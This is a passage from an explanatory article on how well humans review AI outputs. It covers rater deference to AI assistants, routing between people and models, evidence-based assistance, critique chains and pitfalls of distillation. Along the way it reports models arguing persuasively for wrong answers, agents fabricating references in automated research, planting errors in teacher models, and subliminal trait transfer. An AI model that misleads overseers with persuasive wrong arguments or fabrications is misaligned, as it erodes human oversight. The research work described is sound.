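Participants who saw the right answer after each conversation quickly learned which assistants to trust. Assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong only 21%. After four conversations without this feedback, participants were persuaded 38% of the time by always-right assistants and 48% of the time by always-wrong ones, which wasn't a reliable difference.

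Trust also started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. A good record can therefore lead people to trust a wrong answer. In the first experiment, after assistants had been right four times in a row, their arguments for a false answer shifted participants' confidence about as much as their arguments did overall. In another experiment, participants went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

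These assistants had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and people have poor intuitions about the questions used. Reviewers would probably do better with routine support replies, but their working conditions often resemble those in the experiments without feedback. The shop's reviewer approves a reply and rarely hears what happened to the customer. If the shop told reviewers which approved replies had led to a complaint or a reversed refund, they would at least have something to learn from.

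### The same error under two labels

Even reviewers who have everything they need may leave much of an error uncorrected. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers and a list marking each answer right or wrong. The exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, and the teachers decided what mark it should get. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, while others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told half of them that the 5 came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI grader.

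When the mark was too low, teachers who thought a colleague had graded the work gave marks that were 1.4 points from the fair one on average. Those who thought an AI had graded it were 1.6 points away. The second distance is about 14% larger than the first, or 22% larger after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too high, teachers' beliefs about who had graded the work made no significant difference.

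So the AI label led teachers to leave more of an existing error uncorrected, not to add a new one, and it did so only when the AI had been too harsh. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. If they are real, it might be a mistake to choose the employees most confident with technology as reviewers.

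It isn't clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues think that teachers saw a harsh AI grader as competent, so they didn't change its mark. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

The label also seems to have had a smaller effect than the suggested mark itself. Even when the mark carried a colleague's name and teachers had a complete answer key, they corrected only a little over half of a three-point error. Some said they consider a student's illness or family circumstances when grading. Sympathy might explain why they left a mark too high, but not why they left one too low. More likely, they started from the suggested 5 and didn't adjust far enough.

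If the shop hid the source of a draft, the label would no longer influence reviewers, but the draft itself still would. To prevent that, the shop would have to ask reviewers to work out the refund before they see the model's figure. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for large refunds than for every reply.

### Checkpoints that did reduce errors

The best evidence for human review comes from social science. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out studies using four large sets of survey, health and historical data. In 100 runs, AI agents did everything from choosing a question to writing the paper. In another 100, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication.

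Three experts assessed the results without being told which arrangement had produced them. They found at least one critical failure in 72% of the fully automated runs and 16% of the runs with checkpoints. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the automated runs and three of the runs with checkpoints. The gap was widest for population registers from Qing-dynasty China, on which the model probably had very little training data. The failure rate for these was 88% without checkpoints and 16% with them.

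That comparison changes two things at once, the human checkpoints and the fixed code. A further 80 runs on two of the datasets tested them separately:

| Runs with a critical failure | With human checkpoints | Without human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code handles the data | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| AI handles the data | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

On average, the checkpoints lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points and the fixed code lowered it by 30. With only 40 runs on each side, a 20-point difference could be due to chance. It is still the best estimate of what the people contributed, and it is much smaller than the headline 56-point drop, from 72% to 16%.

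The definition of failure also favours the checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues counted a flawed study as a success if a person refused to publish it. In the runs with safeguards, 35 of 100 studies lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures, probably because a person had stopped most of the rest. The definition is reasonable for counting escaped errors, but it leaves out sound studies that a reviewer wrongly blocked. The assessment also wasn't perfectly blind, since only the arrangement with checkpoints could produce a record that ended with a person's refusal.

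One of the rejected studies shows how a checkpoint can work. The system tested whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation in the people it covered by comparing them with city dwellers who weren't in the scheme. The comparison is valid only if the two groups had been changing in similar ways before the scheme began, and a standard test, run by the fixed code, showed that they hadn't. The AI reviewers at first understated the problem and treated it as something the study could work around. Over several rounds of criticism they treated it as more serious, but they couldn't fix it, and the person in charge refused to publish.

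This reviewer had several advantages over the freelancers, the Greek teachers and the primary care doctors. The test result didn't depend on the model's judgment and pointed directly at the flaw, whereas the freelancers had only what they happened to find online. The reviewer also had a specific question to answer at each checkpoint, and had to approve the research question and the method before seeing the final results, while the Greek teachers saw the suggested mark before they chose their own. Finally, the reviewer could reject the whole study. A doctor with a nearly finished reply and a patient waiting may be more inclined to change a few words and send it.

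Zhu and colleagues didn't test these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most. The 80 extra runs suggest that people can't easily make up for unreliable work earlier in the process. When the AI handled the data itself, 45% of the studies had a critical failure even though a person had reviewed them at all three checkpoints.

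## Does an AI assistant make the human reviewer more accurate?

If its reviewers miss too many errors, the shop could give them an AI assistant. The assistant might find the relevant paragraph of the refund policy, point out a doubtful sentence, or tell the reviewer whether the small model's reply is right. But reviewers who already tend to defer to one model may defer to the assistant too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

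*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test of this in which 416 people recruited online made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. They judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, whether an AI system's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people answered each item without help, three with one kind of assistance, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

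Unlike the shop's reviewers, the unaided raters answered the question themselves, without seeing a model's answer. Shi and colleagues compared the raters' answers with those of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

In one version, Sonnet gave the rater up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short argument. The rater couldn't see which one was Sonnet's top choice. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing alternatives would help raters notice when the top choice was wrong.

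In the other version, Gemini split the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. It used the share of matching answers as its confidence score, filled in the high-confidence answers, and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit the filled-in ones. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts again or combined all the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

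Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items that the raters get right and the model gets wrong, where using the raters' answer would fix an error. The risk is the share that the raters get wrong and the model gets right. The opportunity divided by the model's error rate is the raters' accuracy on the items the model gets wrong. Without help, the raters had an opportunity of 12.7% against Sonnet, which was wrong on 34.7% of items, so they were right on about 37% of Sonnet's errors.

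| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy of raters without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of raters with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| When the model was right, without and with help | 76% and 84% | 78% and 89% |
| When the model was wrong, without and with help | 36.7% and 20.6% | 36.2% and 21.8% |

Showing raters Sonnet's candidate answers barely changed their overall accuracy, but it made them much more likely to be wrong when Sonnet was wrong. Out of 1,000 items, Sonnet would get 347 wrong. Unaided raters would answer 127 of those correctly, compared with 71 for raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers.

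The overall figure hides this because it combines a gain and a loss. If a is the model's accuracy, then

change in raters' accuracy = a × (change when the model is right) + (1 − a) × (change when the model is wrong)

For candidate answers, the change in rater accuracy is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, a loss of 0.8 points. If the model had been right 90% of the time and the raters had changed in the same way, their accuracy would have risen by 5 points. The assistance would have looked like a success, although the raters would have lost just as much of their ability to catch the model's errors.

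Three of the researchers work at Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded to build better judges by combining people and models, so they presumably hoped for a better result.

### How the help misled people

When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong, raters rarely picked the right answer. Of those who chose a listed answer, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies, which is worse than picking at random. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't following its ranking. They may have found Sonnet's argument for the wrong answer more convincing, or made the same mistake themselves.

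The subtasks were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. On questions about different cultures, however, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. The raters therefore mostly reviewed a model's answers, which the method was meant to avoid.

One item asked which of two replies had pleased a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. All three unaided raters chose the reply the user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and which was better overall, and Gemini answered both with the other reply. All three raters who saw these answers chose that reply too. Both answers reflected the same preference, although the subtasks looked like separate pieces of reasoning.

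Splitting a question into subtasks can also lose a correct answer the model already has. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about other people's birth years, but the raters saw only the subtasks. Their three sessions each started from a different filled-in fact and ended with a different wrong director. One rater saw the right name in the first round and dropped it in the second.

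The effects varied a lot between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medicine calls for treating groups differently. Few raters knew the answers to these questions, but Sonnet answered most of them correctly. Candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on questions that require searching the web. Sonnet wrote the candidate answers without the search tool it had when Shi and colleagues measured its own accuracy, so the raters were getting advice from a less capable system than the one measured.

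The results on robot plans are the most worrying for safety because raters with an assistant approved more unsafe plans. Unaided raters judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, but this fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. Assisted raters also approved more of the safe plans, so their accuracy on those rose.

These comparisons are observational because Shi and colleagues recruited people for the three conditions in separate rounds and can't establish that they assigned them at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, compared with 21 who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks, so a few unusually careful raters could explain part of the difference in results. The researchers also couldn't afford to test both methods with both models, so subtasks may have done slightly better overall because of Gemini rather than the method.

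Differences between groups of raters probably don't explain the main result. With both kinds of help, accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points on items the model got wrong and rose on the other items. If the assisted raters had just been less careful, accuracy should have fallen on both sets of items.

### Choosing between the person and the model

Even if the AI assistant's help doesn't work, the shop could keep its reviewers unaided and use either Sonnet's answer or the reviewer's, whichever is more likely to be right. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items, and the unaided raters were right on another 12.7%, so always choosing correctly between them would give 78.0% accuracy.

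This ceiling includes lucky guesses. On the yes-or-no questions about deception, Sonnet was right on 46.6% of the test items, and a perfect choice between Sonnet's answers and the raters' would have been right on 61.5%. Replacing the raters with a coin flip would have raised the ceiling to about 73%, because the coin would have been right on about half of Sonnet's errors. A high ceiling can therefore result from frequent disagreement between two judges, even if neither knows something the other doesn't.

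The same caution applies when comparing people with a second model. Unaided raters' errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did, and pairing a model with people gave a higher ceiling than pairing the two models. Some of this difference comes from real human knowledge, such as on the unsafe plans, but guessing also makes errors overlap less.

Routing means sending each item to the person or the model according to a prediction of who is more likely to be right. Sending an item to the person fixes an answer if only the person would get it right, and spoils one if only the model would. Like any correction step, routing improves on the model's accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

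The unaided raters were right and Sonnet wrong in 12.7% of cases (the opportunity), and the reverse was true in 15.5% (the risk). A router with a moderately useful signal might send people 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. It would gain 7.6 points of accuracy and lose 6.2, for a net gain of 1.4. A router has to be very good at telling the two groups apart to get close to the maximum gain of 12.7 points.

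The real routers fell well short of a perfect one. On the test items, Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, the best of three simple routers with unaided raters scored 68.0%, and a perfect router would have scored 79.1%. Shi and colleagues also tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, and pairing of model and raters. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two judges alone.

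Most of the routers relied on confidence, which fails when a model is consistently wrong. On the unsafe robot plans, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, and one router scored this as high confidence. It kept Sonnet's answer in 39 cases where the raters had the right one. Another router, trained to combine the confidence of Gemini and the raters, chose Gemini's answer on every item and missed all 418 chances to correct it.

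Shi and colleagues tested a router that reads the question, which might avoid this problem. They gave GPT-5.4-mini written rules, based on an earlier study, about which questions people answer better. The rules didn't carry over to the new questions, and across the eight datasets the router averaged about one point below the model alone, a difference that could be chance.

In the earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), routers raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also showed raters the model's two most likely answers on items where its confidence was low. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the items the model had answered correctly. It rose by 5.3 points on the items the model had answered incorrectly, but that gain was not statistically significant.

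That differs from the large drop Shi and colleagues found on items the model got wrong. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues used only items where the model was unsure, so its second answer may have been right more often. But the comparison covers just 122 items, and here too the assistance helped raters much more when the model was already right.

Their version of subtasks failed completely on deception. When asked whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model split the gardening advice into subtasks and included none about suspicious behaviour. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the overall question.

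### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Routing did work in an earlier Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and an AI checker judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

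The checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total, and people were only about 11 points more accurate on them.

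Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing the checker's work to people who judged these difficult sentences, with about 70 people in each group. Most of them didn't improve accuracy. The only one that did showed search results and selected quotes from web pages, without the checker's reasoning, verdict or confidence:

| What the raters saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
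|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly lower than without help |

Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the checker was right, but led to more mistakes when it was wrong. Raters also did worse on the checker's errors when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score. Search results without selected quotes made no difference, so the checker apparently helped by finding the right passage.

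Jain and colleagues also showed raters two complete arguments, one for each verdict. This neither helped nor misled them. The text was twice as long as any other form of help, and the raters may have ignored it.

The evidence for quotes is weaker than it looks in the table. The improvement in overall accuracy had a p-value of 0.023. If that p-value isn't corrected for the nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong almost a fifth of the time. In a follow-up, routing to people who had the quotes reached 91.3% accuracy, two points higher than routing to people without help. But anyone from the earlier experiments could take part, so some of these people had more practice.

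Practice mattered a lot. In a later round, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and routing to them reached 90.3% accuracy. The quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full set of reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than they were alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured the results on, so all the routing figures are probably a little too high.

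Their checker was unusually well suited to routing. It did one task, had a search tool, and ran 50 times on every sentence, and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. Shi and colleagues used five runs across eight very different datasets. The shop's task is closer to fact-checking, so routing might work better there than it did in the 2026 results, if the shop can measure confidence equally well.

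### Citations in a courtroom

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year in debt cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that it should have denied 4% of the requests outright and ordered a smaller payment in 10%.

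Their assistant goes through a fixed list of legal requirements. For each one, it finds relevant pages in the case file, extracts quotes and tables, and checks that they appear in the file. It then writes a recommendation and an explanation, which cite those passages. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the original page, with the passage highlighted where possible.

The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They saved the most time on requirements that involved searching through many pages, such as finding the date of the debtor's last payment and checking that the claim wasn't too old.

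Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the assistant itself. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. The one-point difference between the assistant alone and students with the assistant could be due to chance. On the date of last payment, students improved from 78% to 88% with the assistant, which scored 87% alone. On whether the request matched the original complaint, students with the assistant scored 91%, slightly below the assistant's 93%.

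Some of the improvement also came from fewer false alarms. Of the 11 reviews in which the case had a defect serious enough for rejection, unaided students caught eight and assisted students nine. On the same requirements, the share of sound cases that students accepted rose from 82% without the assistant to 91% with it. The assistant helped more when the amount of the judgment was too high, which unaided students caught in 11 of 18 cases and assisted students in 17 of 18.

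Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but unaided students generally got more of the same cases right. Shi and colleagues' pattern therefore appears here too, but on a much smaller scale. It did little harm because the assistant made so few mistakes.

The experiment can't show how much the citations contributed, because assisted students saw both the assistant's recommendation and the cited passages, and nobody saw a recommendation without citations. The students were also new to the work and had ten minutes per case instead of the court's four. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which should show whether reviewers keep checking the citations after months of finding that the assistant is usually right.

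### Critics, and critics of critics

An assistant can also criticise an answer without offering one of its own. OpenAI trained CriticGPT (2024) to criticise ChatGPT's code, using programs with bugs people had planted, and also tested it on bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The critic caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did alone, but Jain and colleagues point out that the combination didn't outperform the critic on its own.

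CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest because general-purpose models can write detailed critiques without its special training, as GPT-5.5 did in Litvak's test on psychology papers. But someone still has to decide which of the problems they report are real.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that decision gets easier if people judge critiques of critiques. In the study, 32 people answered exam questions. Other people then compared two of these answers, wrote a critique, and gave their own final answer. At the next level, someone compared two critiques in the same way, and so on.

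With only people involved, accuracy on high-school mathematics rose from 66.3% for first answers to 82.5% for critiques, 90.6% for critiques of critiques, and 93.8% for critiques of those. Part of the gain comes from having more people work on each question. A majority vote of five separate answers, which takes about as much effort as a critique of critiques, was 81.8% accurate. On an English exam, though, critiques of critiques did no better than a vote among ordinary critiques.

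The results were less consistent when models wrote the answers and critiques. People who compared two answers from a model were 2 to 7 points more accurate than the answers were, which is encouraging because these people did worse than the models when they answered the questions alone. But adding a third level of critique lowered accuracy in three of four tests. Each drop amounts to only one to three questions, so the third level had no clear benefit.

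Wen and colleagues also left out every question that the model always got wrong. That makes sense if the aim is to give people both right and wrong answers to compare, but it removes the errors on which a model's answers and critiques are most likely to agree, so the experiment can't show whether people would catch those errors.

### Help that adds evidence

An assistant helps a reviewer most when it provides evidence from outside the model, such as a page of a case file or a quote from a website, that the reviewer can check the model's answer against. An argument for the answer helps much less, because a model that has made a mistake can usually write a convincing argument for it. At the shop, an assistant would help more by showing the payment record and the relevant paragraph of the policy than by arguing that the reply is correct.

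The studies give stronger support to the claim that a checker's verdict and explanation can mislead reviewers than to the claim that evidence alone helps them. Jain and colleagues found that adding a verdict and an explanation to the evidence made people worse at catching the checker's errors, and the results from Shi and colleagues and from the law students point the same way. The claim that evidence alone helps rests mainly on one fact-checking experiment, and the benefit disappeared as raters gained experience.

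Showing reviewers the assistant's verdict can sometimes help. The law students saw a verdict for every requirement and became more accurate, because the assistant was better than they were and they could quickly check what it cited. If the shop's assistant is right far more often than the shop's reviewers, showing them its verdict will probably raise accuracy. But the reviewers will then contribute less themselves, and the shop could get much of the same benefit by using the assistant alone.

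Evidence can mislead people too, because a model still chooses what to show. If it quotes last year's refund policy, the reviewer will see a genuine quote that supports the wrong answer. An assistant also can't quote a warning that the reply has left out. The court assistant handles omissions by checking every case against the same list of requirements, so missing evidence counts as a finding. However, Worledge and colleagues didn't test the list separately from the assistant's other features.

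Even the best help can't make reviewers catch errors that never reach them. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the checker made about 236 errors on the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences where the checker was confident, so nobody would have reviewed them under this system.

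## What goes wrong when a model is trained on a stronger model's corrections?

The shop's small model can get worse when engineers train it on the larger model's corrections, even if those corrections are good. In Kongsilp's experiment, the student model got worse even with a perfect judge, probably because most of the training examples came from one kind of task. The teacher can also cause problems, even when it is much more capable than the student.

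### Continuing the student's mistake

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own answer token by token. This works well if the teacher could still reach the right answer from what the student has written so far, but it often can't once the student has made a mistake.

The student is asked for 17 × 6 + 8, which equals 110, and writes "17 × 6 = 92. So 92 + 8 = 100." The probabilities below are invented, and each word or number counts as one token.

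| Next token | Student's probability (p) | Teacher's probability (q) | Added to the loss, ln(p/q) | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "92" | 40% | 1% | +3.7 | much less likely |
| "So" | 90% | 95% | −0.05 | slightly more likely |
| "100" | 92% | 98% | −0.06 | slightly more likely |
| "Wait", if the student had written it instead of "So" | 3% | 1% | +1.1 | less likely |

The first score corrects the student's error. After that, the teacher predicts what usually follows a line like "17 × 6 = 92", which is more arithmetic. It gives the wrong final answer a high score because 92 + 8 does equal 100. If the student had stopped to check its work, training would have discouraged that too. In a long solution, hundreds of tokens of poor guidance may follow the one useful correction.

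*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how well a teacher model of 4 billion parameters could complete math solutions started by a student of 1.7 billion. The researchers cut 300 of the student's solutions at eight points, from the beginning to seven-eighths of the way through, and had the teacher finish each one 16 times. When the student's solution was correct, the teacher succeeded at least 93% of the time wherever it took over. When the solution was wrong but the teacher could usually solve the problem, its success rate fell from 82% at the beginning to 29% at the last cut, where half of its failures ended in the student's wrong answer. About a third of all training tokens came from points where the teacher would rarely have reached the right answer.

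The teacher could still criticise the work. When the researchers asked it to list the student's errors, 73% to 81% of those it listed were real, and this share barely depended on whether it could continue the solution correctly. But that figure doesn't measure how many errors the teacher missed, and it includes complaints about later lines that only repeated the original mistake.

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave teacher models a harder test by asking them whether partial solutions were correct so far. Even with a correct worked solution for comparison, the teachers flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the partial solutions that contained an error. These teachers were copies of their students, so a stronger teacher might do better. Still, a model that can list errors on request may not notice them when asked whether there are any.

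### Critique first, or stop early

CriticOPD, the method proposed in the study with the 300 solutions, uses the teacher's ability to criticise. For each wrong solution, the teacher receives the correct answer, lists the errors and suggests a short fix for each. The student keeps its work up to the last error and uses the critique to write a new ending. The teacher scores that ending with the critique as part of its input, but the student trains on it without the critique, because it won't have one in normal use.

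In the arithmetic example, the critique would include the correct product, 102 for 17 × 6, which makes "Wait" a sensible next word. The researchers measured this effect by comparing passages that corrected an error with passages that continued it. The teacher's scores favoured the correction by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it.

CriticOPD raised the student's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 54.7%, compared with 50.1% for ordinary on-policy distillation. When the student saw only the correct answer and no critique, its average was 48.7%, lower than with the ordinary method. The researchers suggest that in that case the student learned to state answers without the reasoning that leads to them.

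The student improved much less at recovering from its own mistakes. When it started from wrong partial solutions, it reached the right answer only 2.3 percentage points more often than a student trained the ordinary way. The method also needs the correct answers in advance, which the shop doesn't have for most of its customers' questions.

Another remedy is to train only on the early part of a failed answer, before the teacher's guidance deteriorates. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found the same decline in teachers that could see a worked solution. Their method trains on right answers in full but cuts off wrong ones at the point where the teacher's uncertainty starts to differ between right and wrong answers. This did better than ordinary self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information.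 The method also uses a different loss for wrong answers, so shortening them may explain only part of the gain.

The CriticOPD experiments include a cruder version of this remedy, which trains the student on only the first 8,192 tokens of each answer. It raised the average from 50.1% to 52.6%, about half of CriticOPD's gain. But the student gets no guidance on the later parts of long answers, which it still has to write when people use it.

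### The loss can fall while accuracy falls

Training a model only on the questions it gets wrong can make it less accurate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tried this with a student and teacher of the same sizes as in the CriticOPD experiments. From 8,000 mathematics problems, they chose 1,034 that the student couldn't solve reliably and trained it on 904 of them. The training loss kept falling, which means the student was becoming more like the teacher, but its accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight results would go in the same direction only 0.8% of the time.

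The evidence from the eight configurations is weaker than it looks. One used no teacher, and another trained the student to imitate worked solutions. The five closely matched distillation set-ups all lost accuracy too, but five results in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The test had only 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7% on one run and 40% on two others. If the baseline came from a lucky run, several configurations would look harmful at once. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −20, −6.7 and 0 points.

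The loss could plausibly mislead, though, because it measures how closely the student's predictions of what comes next in its own text match the teacher's. If that text already contains a mistake, their predictions can match perfectly on a wrong answer, as they nearly do on "100" in the example.

Training on wrong answers isn't always harmful. When Yang and colleagues used the same software on a weaker student and didn't restrict training to its failures, its score on school mathematics rose from 43.6% to 48.2%. In the CriticOPD experiments, ordinary distillation raised the student's average from 34.1% to 50.1%, even though 61% of the training tokens came from wrong answers. The student in *Correcting or Continuing?* already solved about 90% of a typical sample of the training problems, so its score may have had more room to fall. The studies differ in several ways, so it isn't clear whether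 the choice of problems or the student's starting ability matters more.

A small pilot by Qiu and Agarwal shows a similar gap between learning a correction and using it. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, marked an error in each of the student's failed solutions and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher then wrote a correction, and the researchers kept only corrections that led to the right answer and made sense on their own. They fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on these corrections in place of a quarter, half or all of the usual self-distillation steps.

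The more of these corrections a model trained on, the better it predicted corrections for new questions. But when it had to continue from an error without help, it did worse than a model trained only by self-distillation. Compared with the untrained models, replacing all the usual steps also lowered average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger one.

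An improvement would have been hard to detect in the pilot because it tested only 20 or 25 new questions per model, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of them right. The drop on the competition benchmarks is more worrying because those tests left plenty of room for improvement.

Even a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the student learned from the content of the corrections. Qiu and Agarwal also trained students with the teacher set to a reasoning mode, in which these models normally work through a problem at length before answering. The students had that mode switched off, and the teacher only scored their text, without writing any reasoning of its own. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter students scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher when the teacher was given only the problem than when it was also given the worked solution. Most of their gain seems to have come from the teacher's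 reasoning mode, not from the worked solution.

### Copying the teacher's own errors

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly will also make the teacher's mistakes. How quickly it picks them up depends on how training measures the difference between the two models. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

forward KL = Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

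reverse KL = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here v runs over every possible next token, p is the student's probability for it, and q is the teacher's. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for never using a token that the teacher often uses. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so a token the student almost never writes adds little to the loss. The loss in the arithmetic example, averaged over the tokens the student writes, is reverse KL.

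Both are zero only when student and teacher match exactly. The difference is in the speed. Suppose the teacher makes an error 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time. To a first approximation, one training step changes the log-odds of the error, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to these amounts:

forward: 2(q − p) ≈ 0.4

reverse: 2p(1 − p)[ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ] ≈ 0.008

Here p and q are the student's and the teacher's probabilities of making the error. The forward push is about 50 times as strong.

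In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teacher models to test whether students would learn it. They trained teachers from four model families to score eight items in a list, but to end the list after the seventh item about 20% of the time. The students almost never made this mistake at first. Training them for 42 steps with forward KL raised their error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. Fine-tuning students on the teacher's own answers raised it by 19 to 23 points, so they made the mistake about as often as the teacher did.

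The researchers then enlarged the reverse-KL update at the one decision where the error occurs, without changing its direction. This time the students learned the error, which is good evidence that they hadn't learned it before because the update was too weak.

The protection is temporary. With five times as many training steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students learned the error under reverse KL. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in 0.11% of its answers learned it within 42 steps. Reverse KL might also make students slower to learn useful habits they rarely show, although Li and colleagues didn't test that.

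Many tests have the model choose its most likely token every time, which can hide an inherited error. In ordinary use, a model picks among likely tokens at random. For the Qwen3 students, closing the list early was rarely the most likely choice, so their test answers looked nearly perfect even when they made the mistake as often as the teacher in ordinary use. If the shop's larger model leaves the return deadline out of one reply in five, the small model could learn to do the same and still pass such a test. The engineers should therefore test several randomly sampled replies to each question.

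### A capable teacher for the wrong task

A teacher's general habits can also conflict with the task. Models that transcribe scanned pages tend to correct misspelled words, which is a mistake if the task is to copy the page exactly. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a general model as the teacher with the same model after training on 200,000 copying examples. Both teachers had the correct transcription while they scored the student's text.

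| | General teacher | Teacher trained to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Made the student's wrong tokens clearly more likely | 5.88% | 1.48% |
| Made the student's wrong tokens clearly less likely | 20.5% | 69.6% |
| Student's final score on altered words | 54.4% | 59.9% |

The first two rows cover about 37,600 wrong tokens. "Clearly" means by more than 10 percentage points. Both teachers rarely gave harmful scores. The larger difference is that the general teacher failed to discourage most mistakes. It was still better than no teacher, since a student trained without one, using rewards for accurate copying, scored 51.5%.

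Even the trained teacher became less useful as the student improved. The researchers had it score successive versions of a student that was learning without its help. When the student had correctly copied a token from an altered word, the teacher preferred a wrong token 9.5% of the time after 100 steps and 42.9% after 300. By then the student may have been getting harder words right, including some that the teacher would have changed to wrong ones. The researchers therefore reduce the teacher's influence as the student's scores rise, and switch it off on pages where one of the student's attempts is nearly perfect.

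### Traits in unrelated data

Engineers could remove every wrong correction and still pass on something they didn't intend to the weaker model. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that doesn't mention those preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning.

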